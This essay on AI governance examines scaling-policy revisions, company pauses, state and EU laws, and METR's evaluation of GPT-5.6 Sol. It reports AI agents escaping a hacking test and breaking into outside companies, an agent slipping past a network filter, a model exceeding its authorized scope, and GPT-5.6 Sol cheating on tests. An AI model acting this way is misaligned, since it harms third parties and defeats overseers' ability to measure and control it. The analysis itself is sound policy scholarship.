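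The pause commitment fared worse. Under version 2.2 of the policy, once a model required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training models that capable until the security was in place. The policy's opening summary called it a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. Under the current text, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, one that could automate Anthropic's own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it matches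 them.

These conditions leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic is still free to pause in that case, as an April 2026 clarification said, but it has no duty to. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in competing than in safety. And a company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, since the research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic said in the same policy that this situation had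 not yet arisen, so it dropped the commitment before it had to choose between keeping it and keeping up with competitors.

The old commitment was also weaker than its first-page summary suggested. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection.

Gordon Brown's golden rule came under similar pressure. The rule applied over an economic cycle, and the Treasury decided when a cycle began. In July 2005, when many forecasters doubted that Brown would meet the rule, the Treasury moved the start of the cycle from 1999 to 1997, which made the rule about £12 billion easier to meet. The Treasury cited revised statistics on national output, and it may have been right to do so, but few people outside it thought the timing was a coincidence.

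Some of Anthropic's smaller revisions look more like this redating than version 3.0 does. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating its security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. In July 2026 it redefined the threshold at which automated research counts as a dramatic acceleration. Under the new definition, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools speed up research enormously but overall progress does not accelerate.

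Each change came with a technical reason, and some of the reasons are good, but the body bound by the rule also judged those reasons. The change in Version 3.0 was more drastic and more openly acknowledged. A closer parallel to it is the Treasury's decision in November 2008 to openly set aside the golden rule during the financial crisis.

Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promises to grade itself against the public goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that Anthropic accepts that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it but says they are not hard commitments.

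British politicians eventually stopped trusting Chancellors to measure their own compliance with fiscal rules. In 2010 a new government gave the job of producing the official forecasts to the Office for Budget Responsibility. Chancellors still write the rules and often change them, but they no longer decide alone whether they are on course to meet them.

### OpenAI stops training

In 2026 OpenAI restricted its AI development more than its published rules required. In July, during a test of hacking skills, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models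 it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation it monitors.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models that reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August the company concluded that its unreleased model Astra might reach that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra did. OpenAI kept many Astra experiments paused until they met a stricter security standard, so the if-then rule had some effect in those cases. But the framework had no threshold for agents that escape from a test and attack another company. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

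A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) presents the pauses and the withheld model as part of a deliberate policy of pacing. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

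These decisions are evidence that a commercial developer will sometimes give something up for safety, but weaker evidence that scaling policies bind anyone. OpenAI used its discretion to do more than its policy required, and could have used it to do less. The pressure on OpenAI was also partly external, because the break-in had angered another company and drawn regulators' attention.

Inside OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could have overruled management. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can stop a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's board could have refused version 3.0 of the company's scaling policy, because it approves every change. The board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit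 Trust, but the Trust can influence the board in the longer run because it can appoint a majority of the directors.

Outsiders had much less say. No American AI law let an official order OpenAI to stop training, withhold GPT-6.1 Astra or release it. The European Commission could have restricted the model once it reached the European market. People who wanted Anthropic to keep its old promise could criticize the company, stop buying from it or, if they worked there, resign.

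### Technologists as judges of risk

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that frameworks like these let the wrong people make life-or-death decisions. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and their main subject is military AI, but they object to developers setting risk tolerances in general. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will accept, and a risk threshold is the measured level above which somebody has to act. An engineer can measure whether a system exceeds a threshold, but the underlying tolerance depends on what people value.

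Khlaaf and Myers West take the distinction between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, which he took to be the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought a technologist's job in a democracy ended with estimating the risk, and that giving experts the power to decide whether to accept it was a mark of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations now make that decision themselves, and invoke an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify tolerances that nobody else agreed to.

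Starr also distinguished between societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people at once, and individual risk, which concerns each person's own chance of dying. Democracies generally weigh both. The scaling policies consider almost only societal risk, so a model that contributed to a thousand separate deaths over a year might never reach a threshold. Other company rules may cover such deaths, but they do not usually require a developer to hold a model back.

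The nuclear precedent is less democratic than it may sound. Starr, an engineer, suggested the number himself. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a safety goal under which a power plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. The commissioners were appointees, and Flinders and Buller would call the arrangement institutional depoliticization. It still differed from a scaling policy in important ways, because the commission published its proposal, took public comments and had no reactors to sell, and Congress could have changed its powers.

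Developers can reply that they filled a gap. No legislature had set a tolerance for AI, and a company that waited for one would have released its models under no threshold. Developers also say they do not want to keep setting the thresholds themselves. Anthropic recommends that third parties, preferably under national regulation, decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. In late 2026 OpenAI called for shared thresholds, so that a careful company would not lose business to a careless one. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI wants developers to prove before each new threshold that they have adequate safeguards, and says it would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of it.

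The first reply fairly describes 2023 but does not justify the arrangement indefinitely. The second is hard to accept as stated, because companies that call for regulation in general often resist particular laws. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 a year later. Khlaaf and Myers West also stress how much the industry lobbies. Their proposal and Anthropic's still overlap more than the difference in tone suggests, since both would have someone other than the developer judge whether the risk is acceptable.

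### When the law requires a framework

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required every large frontier developer in California to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law defines which catastrophes the framework must cover, so developers no longer make that one of the four judgements. They still decide how much risk is acceptable, because each company sets its own thresholds, and a company with lax thresholds complies as long as it publishes and follows them. A company can also change its thresholds, much as Brown redated his economic cycle, if it publishes its reasons within a month.

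New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Judges would have had to decide over time what was unreasonable, as they do for cars and medicines. In negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators dropped that prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The law that takes effect in January 2027 adds a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

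The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to write down and justify criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable, and to proceed with a model only if it meets them. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act still requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and those that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

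The developer still proposes the level of risk, but the AI Office sees the full framework and can press for changes. If the developer refuses, the Commission can use its powers under the Act to fine it or restrict its model. The code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that every signatory must assess. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk close to the one it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

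Both OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to these rules by writing a second document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under California's law and as a public summary for the EU code. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework still contains internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense instead of the statutory one. Separate documents let a company promise more in its voluntary policy without turning every promise into a legal duty. But the promises people argue about most, such as Anthropic's old commitment to pause, are mostly in the documents that companies can change most freely.

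The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. These terms concern who checks a company's decisions but do not set a level of acceptable risk.

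The accord is the best evidence for the first reading of scaling policies. Trump could have asked Congress for a law, but he publicly endorsed an arrangement in which companies still decide how much risk is acceptable. If a disaster follows, he can say that the companies gave their word. This is close to what Burnham meant by depoliticization, though Trump's personal involvement makes it harder for him to claim that the matter was never his responsibility.

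### The five questions, asked twice

This section concerns one choice, which is how much risk of catastrophe a developer may accept when it releases a model. Before 2023, executives made that choice in private.

| | Voluntary policy | California and New York | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides now | Executives, under a board | Executives, under a board | Executives, subject to the Commission |
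| Who can reopen the choice | The company; legislators by passing a new law | The company, with published reasons; legislators by amending the law | The Commission and the courts; legislators by amending the Act |
| What the public sees | Harms and thresholds, but seldom a level of risk | The same, with reasons for material changes | Usually a summary |
| Who has standing to object | Staff, through internal channels | Staff, whom the law protects; only the state can sue for penalties | The developer in court; others by complaint |
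| Outcome | Somewhat more open | More open | More open, especially to officials |

None of these arrangements removes the choice from politics, because legislatures can still set a level of risk by ordinary law. The voluntary policies have changed what outsiders can see far more than they have changed who decides. The American laws make it harder for developers to break their promises, but not much harder to rewrite them. The EU is the only jurisdiction of these where a public authority can reject a developer's own view of acceptable risk, though the public there sees less of the developer's framework than officials do.

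All three are weakest on standing. Anthropic must share the full text of its risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously and are promised protection from retaliation. People who live near a possible attack target, or who depend on a hospital that hackers could shut down, have no comparable right to see or contest the assessment.

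## Do evaluations leave political choices to the evaluators?

Evaluators make political choices, mainly when they design a test and interpret its results. They decide which dangers to look for, what counts as success and how confident they need to be, and no experiment can settle these questions. In most current arrangements, however, the developer decides what happens to the model afterwards and can ignore the evaluators' advice.

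### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (2026), a non-profit research group, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was concerned about a catastrophic loss of human control over AI, which could become more likely if models can do AI research without people. METR focused more on what the model could do than on what it tended to do, because it thinks models' limited ability is still the main thing preventing such a catastrophe. Other experts could reasonably disagree with that judgment, and a group more worried about fraud or lost jobs would have run a different test.

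For its tasks, METR used Time Horizon 1.1, a set of software problems for which it has estimated how long a skilled person would take. Software is a natural choice because AI research involves a lot of programming and a computer can mark many of the answers. But researchers also have to work out which questions are worth asking, and these problems do little to test that ability.

The next step was elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model with unclear instructions or poor tools may look less capable than it is. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for outside assessors and access to the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. METR believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect a model's behavior in a test, so two competent teams could get different results from the same model.

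After scoring the answers, METR compared the results with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the framework's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had written that standard, and it also decided whether to release the model. METR therefore had a lot of freedom over how to measure the danger, but no say in how much danger was acceptable.

### Three scores for one model

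A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can keep running. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. If h is the horizon and t is the human time for a task, the probability of success is

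P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

An invented example shows how much h can depend on which successes the evaluators count. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 60 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 19 hours. If the evaluators, on review, disqualify a third of the successes on the eight-hour tasks, the success rate on those tasks drops to 40 per cent. The horizon then falls to about 5 hours, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

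METR had this problem on a larger scale when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. It calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
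|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does a job as asked, which is what a customer would want to know. But it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

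Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule and covered under the other two. Whoever wrote the scoring rule would have decided whether the law applied, possibly years earlier and without this law in mind. Legislators would also have to choose between the best estimate and the top of the confidence interval, which just reaches 40 hours even under the usual rule. Using the top of the interval would cover more dangerous models but also burden more harmless ones, and statistics can't determine whether missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a harmless one.

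METR based its conclusion on test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the time horizon. That was sensible, but it made the most important finding an expert judgement that drew partly on the company's own figures. METR was also reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because OpenAI would then probably notice anything worse, though a less sympathetic reader might have worried more about the misbehaviour itself.

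### What a measurement can settle

A good test can establish how often a model completes particular tasks under particular conditions, and whether a new model does better than the last one. Other testers can repeat the work and expose mistakes, but no test can establish how much harm is acceptable.

Many questions fall somewhere in between. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, describes the difficulty as one of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A face recognition system either names the right person or doesn't. But a summary of a witness statement can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true, and people will disagree about whether it is good enough. The preprint also cites an experiment in which code written by AI models often passed its automatic checks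 but was still unfit for use.

A precise pass mark can make a contested judgement look like a measurement. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese technical standard for chatbots that requires developers to compile at least 500 questions a model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Anyone with the questions can check the percentages, but the political choice lies in deciding which questions belong in each set.

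### When politics becomes science

Scientization is a more serious charge against evaluators than excessive discretion. The political scientist Martin Marcussen developed the idea in work on central banks in the 2000s. He argued that central banking was becoming a scientific activity, which took it beyond ordinary depoliticization to what he called "apoliticization". When a government delegates interest-rate decisions to a central bank, people can still argue about whether the bank made the right choice. But once they see interest rates as a scientific problem, only people with the right training can join the argument, and a politician who objects looks ignorant.

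The same thing could happen to AI in stages. The public might first ask how much help with a weapon a chatbot may give. Officials and developers then turn this into a question about whether the model has reached a certain capability level, and evaluators argue about whether they elicited its full ability. A nurse or a trade union official can have a sensible opinion on the first question but will struggle to contribute to the last. British ministers presented this kind of change as progress. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes a statement that the technology secretary expected the country's safety institute to move discussion "from the speculative and philosophical, further towards the scientific and empirical".

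Marcussen's account still fits central banks better than AI evaluators. A central bank's economists help set the interest rate, whereas METR could only advise. METR also published its doubts, which makes its conclusions easier to challenge. The charge is most convincing when a developer or a minister cites a test result as though it had already settled whether a release was acceptable.

### What technical testing leaves out

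Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a related criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*, a January 2025 review of the evidence by 96 experts. He follows Nancy Leveson's work on system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who use it and the rules they follow. He argues that the experts confused safety with the reliability of a model. Face recognition can work perfectly and still be dangerous if a government uses it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots get live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

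If an evaluation examines only the model, the obvious remedy for a bad result is to change the model. Other remedies, such as training users, limiting where people may use the system, or banning it in some settings, may never come up. Dobbe also complains that the experts listed risks without explaining how they had chosen them, so readers could not tell who had decided what to leave out.

The criticism is stronger against the experts' method than against their list, which covered jobs, the environment, privacy and the concentration of the AI market as well as weapons. The experts also acknowledged the need for system safety. Dobbe goes too far when he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. If a test shows that a widely available model can help a novice make a pathogen, that is a reason for concern even before anyone has examined each place where people use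 the model. But a good score doesn't justify confidence, because a model that passes may still be unsafe in a hospital.

Yew and Judge are more suspicious of the companies' motives. They adapt a theory the legal scholar Tim Wu developed in 2003 to explain how file-sharing companies designed software to reduce the burden of copyright law. They argue that AI companies use evaluations in a similar way, to influence the laws governments might write. The companies call evaluations rigorous when they want to show that voluntary commitments are enough, and call the science immature when a legislature proposes binding rules. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively or too early. More research makes the voluntary system look more rigorous without making it binding.

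Yew and Judge add that evaluations may still work as intended. The two claims they attribute to companies are also compatible, since a test can be good enough to inform a decision but too crude to write into law. The problem arises if a company relies on a test to justify releasing a model and then says the same test is too uncertain for a regulator to use against it. Yew and Judge show that companies have made both arguments, but not that these arguments caused any law to fail. Illinois has since made audits compulsory, so evaluations have also given legislators something to require.

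In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that even critics who focus on technical details help the industry by drawing attention away from its money and networks of power. This is a useful warning about priorities, but the claim is hard to disprove. If well-meant criticism counts as help for the companies, it isn't clear what evidence could show that a particular evaluation had made them more accountable.

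### Tests that started arguments

Published evaluations have sometimes made a hidden value judgement easier to dispute. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica tested COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses. Somebody therefore had to choose between them, and many people learned this only because outsiders had tested the program. Relins and Birks say that efforts to make police algorithms accountable shaped the rules that public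 services now use for AI.

METR's report had a smaller effect of the same kind. It published all three time horizons, not just the one its usual rule produced, so journalists who had not taken part in the test could explain why the figures were unreliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when you put your boots on. If METR had given only the 11.3-hour figure, outsiders would have had little reason to question it.

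But ProPublica could build its test from public records, whereas METR needed OpenAI's cooperation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It understood the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report as a check for confidential information, and did not change its conclusions because of it. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

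### Private regulators with public aims

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that private evaluators do the technical work while governments set its aims. Hadfield set out the general idea in a 2017 book, and they applied it to AI in 2019. In what they call a regulatory market, a government decides on an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome, and every company in the field has to hire one of them. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that lowers its standards to win customers.

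Hadfield and Clark propose this partly to fix a "democratic deficit". Governments have left much of the detail of AI rules to private standard-setting bodies, whose technical committees are mostly engineers from the companies that will apply the standards. The International Organization for Standardization sells its documents, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards that they were not allowed to share. Private standards worked well for steam boilers in the 1830s because everyone wanted to prevent explosions on riverboats, but people disagree about what makes an algorithm unfair. Hadfield and Clark therefore think that opening up the committees would not be enough, because people who answer to the public should make such choices.

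Their own example doesn't fully solve this problem. In it, a government trying to reduce the risk of biological weapons would appoint an expert group to license companies that test AI models. The tests would have to justify "high confidence" that a model could not give terrorists significant help, and the experts would decide what "high confidence" meant. That judgement isn't purely technical, but the experts would work for a public agency under a mandate that legislators could change. The proposal is therefore a fairly standard case of institutional depoliticization, and a clear improvement on leaving the judgement to the developer.

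Hadfield and Clark also worry that private regulators will collude with their customers or that governments will neglect to supervise them. They give two precedents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad investments, with no formal government oversight. American aviation officials relied too heavily on Boeing to check its own 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Yew and Judge also cite the rating agencies, which earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

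### Who picks the evaluator, and who pays?

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, borrows part of this idea. It is one of four current or promised arrangements for outside evaluation. In the five-question test, the choice at stake is what counts as enough evidence that a model is safe to release, which developers' staff used to decide in private.

| | Government testing by agreement | Embedded evaluators | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
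|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | The government | The company that admits them | The developer | The developer, if it wants one |
| Who pays | The government | Depends on the terms | The developer | The developer may pay |
| Who decides what evidence is enough | The developer | The developer | The developer, in its own framework | The developer, whatever the verifier finds |
| Who can reopen that choice | The developer; legislators | The developer; legislators | The developer; legislators | The developer; legislators; courts after harm |
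| What the public sees | Some of the results | Depends on the terms | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for verifiers |
| Who has standing to object | Nobody outside government and the developer | Depends on the terms | Mainly state officials | People who sue over harm |
| Outcome | Somewhat more open | Little changed unless evaluators can publish | More open about compliance | Slightly more open |

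Government testers depend on a developer's goodwill, though not on its fees. Yew and Judge cite a report that the British institute often keeps private both its results and whether the developer acted on them.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. METR had already made a good argument for such access. If a future model misbehaves less, testers who see only the finished product can't tell whether it has become safer or has learned to hide its misbehaviour. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away. The evaluators' right to publish without the company's approval would probably matter more than whether they work inside it.

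From 2028, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say the audit checks compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers the law's obligations more generally. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and can see unredacted documents. Crowell & Moring add that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. According to Greenberg Traurig, these also go to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General.

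The audit makes it much harder for a developer to break its own promises unnoticed, but the developer still writes those promises and chooses the auditor, who presumably wants to be hired again the following year.

Unlike Hadfield and Clark's plan, California's SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier or achieve a set outcome. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but their pay cannot depend on the results. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

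SB 813 also gives some groups a better chance than others to influence the criteria. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer groups and trade unions, among others, "as appropriate". It must publish its criteria and report the working groups' findings to the legislature, so outsiders can at least see what the engineers and experts recommended.

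An earlier version of the bill would have given private evaluators much more power. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if its model had a private certificate. Anyone the model injured would have had to overcome that presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit to a recognized standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A judge or jury can still decide that a model was not safe enough, even if the evaluator thought it was.

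## Does talk of inevitability or catastrophe close off choices about AI?

Talk of inevitability or catastrophe can hide choices about AI, but there is little evidence that it has narrowed the debate. Influential people often describe AI's future as fixed, or as an emergency that leaves no time for argument. Yet in September 2026 American politicians and executives argued openly about whether to slow AI down. Proposals for a slowdown treat the pace of development as a choice, although several of these proposals would leave most of that choice to the companies.

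### What the charge has to prove

Critics who accuse AI companies or politicians of discursive depoliticization, or presenting a choice as a necessity, need three premises.

1. A speaker presents an outcome as fixed, or an emergency as so pressing that it overrides everything else.
2. People who hear this stop discussing the alternatives.
3. At least one of those alternatives was really available.

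If all three are true, people are failing to make a choice that they still have.

Quotations are enough to establish the first premise. The second is about listeners, so it requires evidence of what they discussed before and after hearing such talk. The third is about what is possible. If nobody could slow AI development, a minister who said so would be telling the truth. Critics usually document the first premise carefully but assume the other two.

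### Thirty-one texts about AI

The most systematic evidence for the first premise comes from Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*. They closely read 31 English-language texts about AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They chose prominent texts that represented different positions, rather than a random sample. Enthusiasts wrote 13, "catastrophists" 10, and critics of both camps 5. The other 3 presented several views.

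They found four themes.

| Theme | What speakers tend to assume | What this can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Human nature | Machines can match human intelligence, and AI affects "humanity" as a whole | Which groups gain and which lose |
| Agency | AI develops by itself and people react | What developers decide to build |
| Economics | Markets should set the pace, or regulation should deal mainly with extinction | Who bears the cost of lost jobs |
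| Time | Progress runs quickly towards a single future | Other possible futures, and time to deliberate |

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues consider time the theme most at odds with democracy. Enthusiasts who want to go faster and catastrophists who want to stop both describe only one future. Appeals to urgency leave no room for slow democratic procedures and favour whoever seems best able to respond, often the AI companies themselves. Critics of the industry also wrote that it was time to act, but against exploitation at AI companies. Urgent language alone is therefore a poor sign of depoliticization, because people use it to start arguments as well as end them.

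The researchers acknowledge that they covered only a visible part of the debate, that short texts for general readers leave out nuance, and that their labels exaggerate the differences between camps. A more serious limitation for the second premise is that they studied what people wrote, not how anyone reacted. They also accept that AI became much more prominent and polarized in this period. Wood's example of immigration shows that people can discuss a subject endlessly while considering few options, so the same could be true of AI, but someone would have to count the options to find out.

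Later events have weakened their technical evidence. They doubted confident timelines partly because GPT-4 was poor at arithmetic and because critics alleged that a demonstration of the coding system Devin was faked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The political argument still holds, because people can have a choice about what to do with a technology even when it advances quickly, but it would be stronger without the claims about what AI can't do.

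### "AI progress cannot be stopped"

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he warned in the same essay of civilization-scale damage unless people intervened quickly. So Amodei treated the arrival of very powerful AI as fixed but its results as open. Whether to build such systems, how fast, and under what conditions are separate choices, and a speaker can treat the first as settled while insisting that the others remain open.

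Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization based in Berlin, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes it a constraint on every other policy instead of an outcome that policy could promote or avoid. People then debate how to align superintelligence with human values and forget to ask which AI systems they want and who should build them.

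The quotations they offer are weaker than the argument. One is Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. That is a claim about what OpenAI could do, and it doesn't imply that nobody could stop it. In another, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse wrote that current trends would have to "grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. This is a forecast, and an analyst who expects a company to keep growing isn't denying that a regulator could close it. Still, readers can easily mistake "this will probably happen" for "this will happen whatever we do", and few forecasters warn them against it.

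On 29 September 2026, President Trump promised that he would "never stifle" a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, and then said, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The promise makes sense only if he could stifle AI, which his next statement seems to deny. Two weeks earlier he had written that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*).

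New Labour's ministers had said that world markets prevented them from acting, but Trump said he had the power to act and would not use it. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", which invites voters to hold him responsible if he is wrong.

He also denied that there was anything to decide. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he called the warnings "a hoax". Denying a danger can close off a choice as effectively as calling it unavoidable, because people see no need for a policy on a problem they think is imaginary. But denial is easier to dispute, and the people he contradicted ran the companies that built the systems.

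### "A rival leaves us no option"

Trump's main argument was competition with China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, and on 29 September he said there would be no "second place". Employees of AI companies make a similar argument about their own rivals. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in July that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each race or slow down, and each scores the outcomes this way: 4 for racing alone, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 for slowing down alone. Each developer then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). But if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed down. A developer who says "we have no option" is right about acting alone, but the two together could choose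 to slow down.

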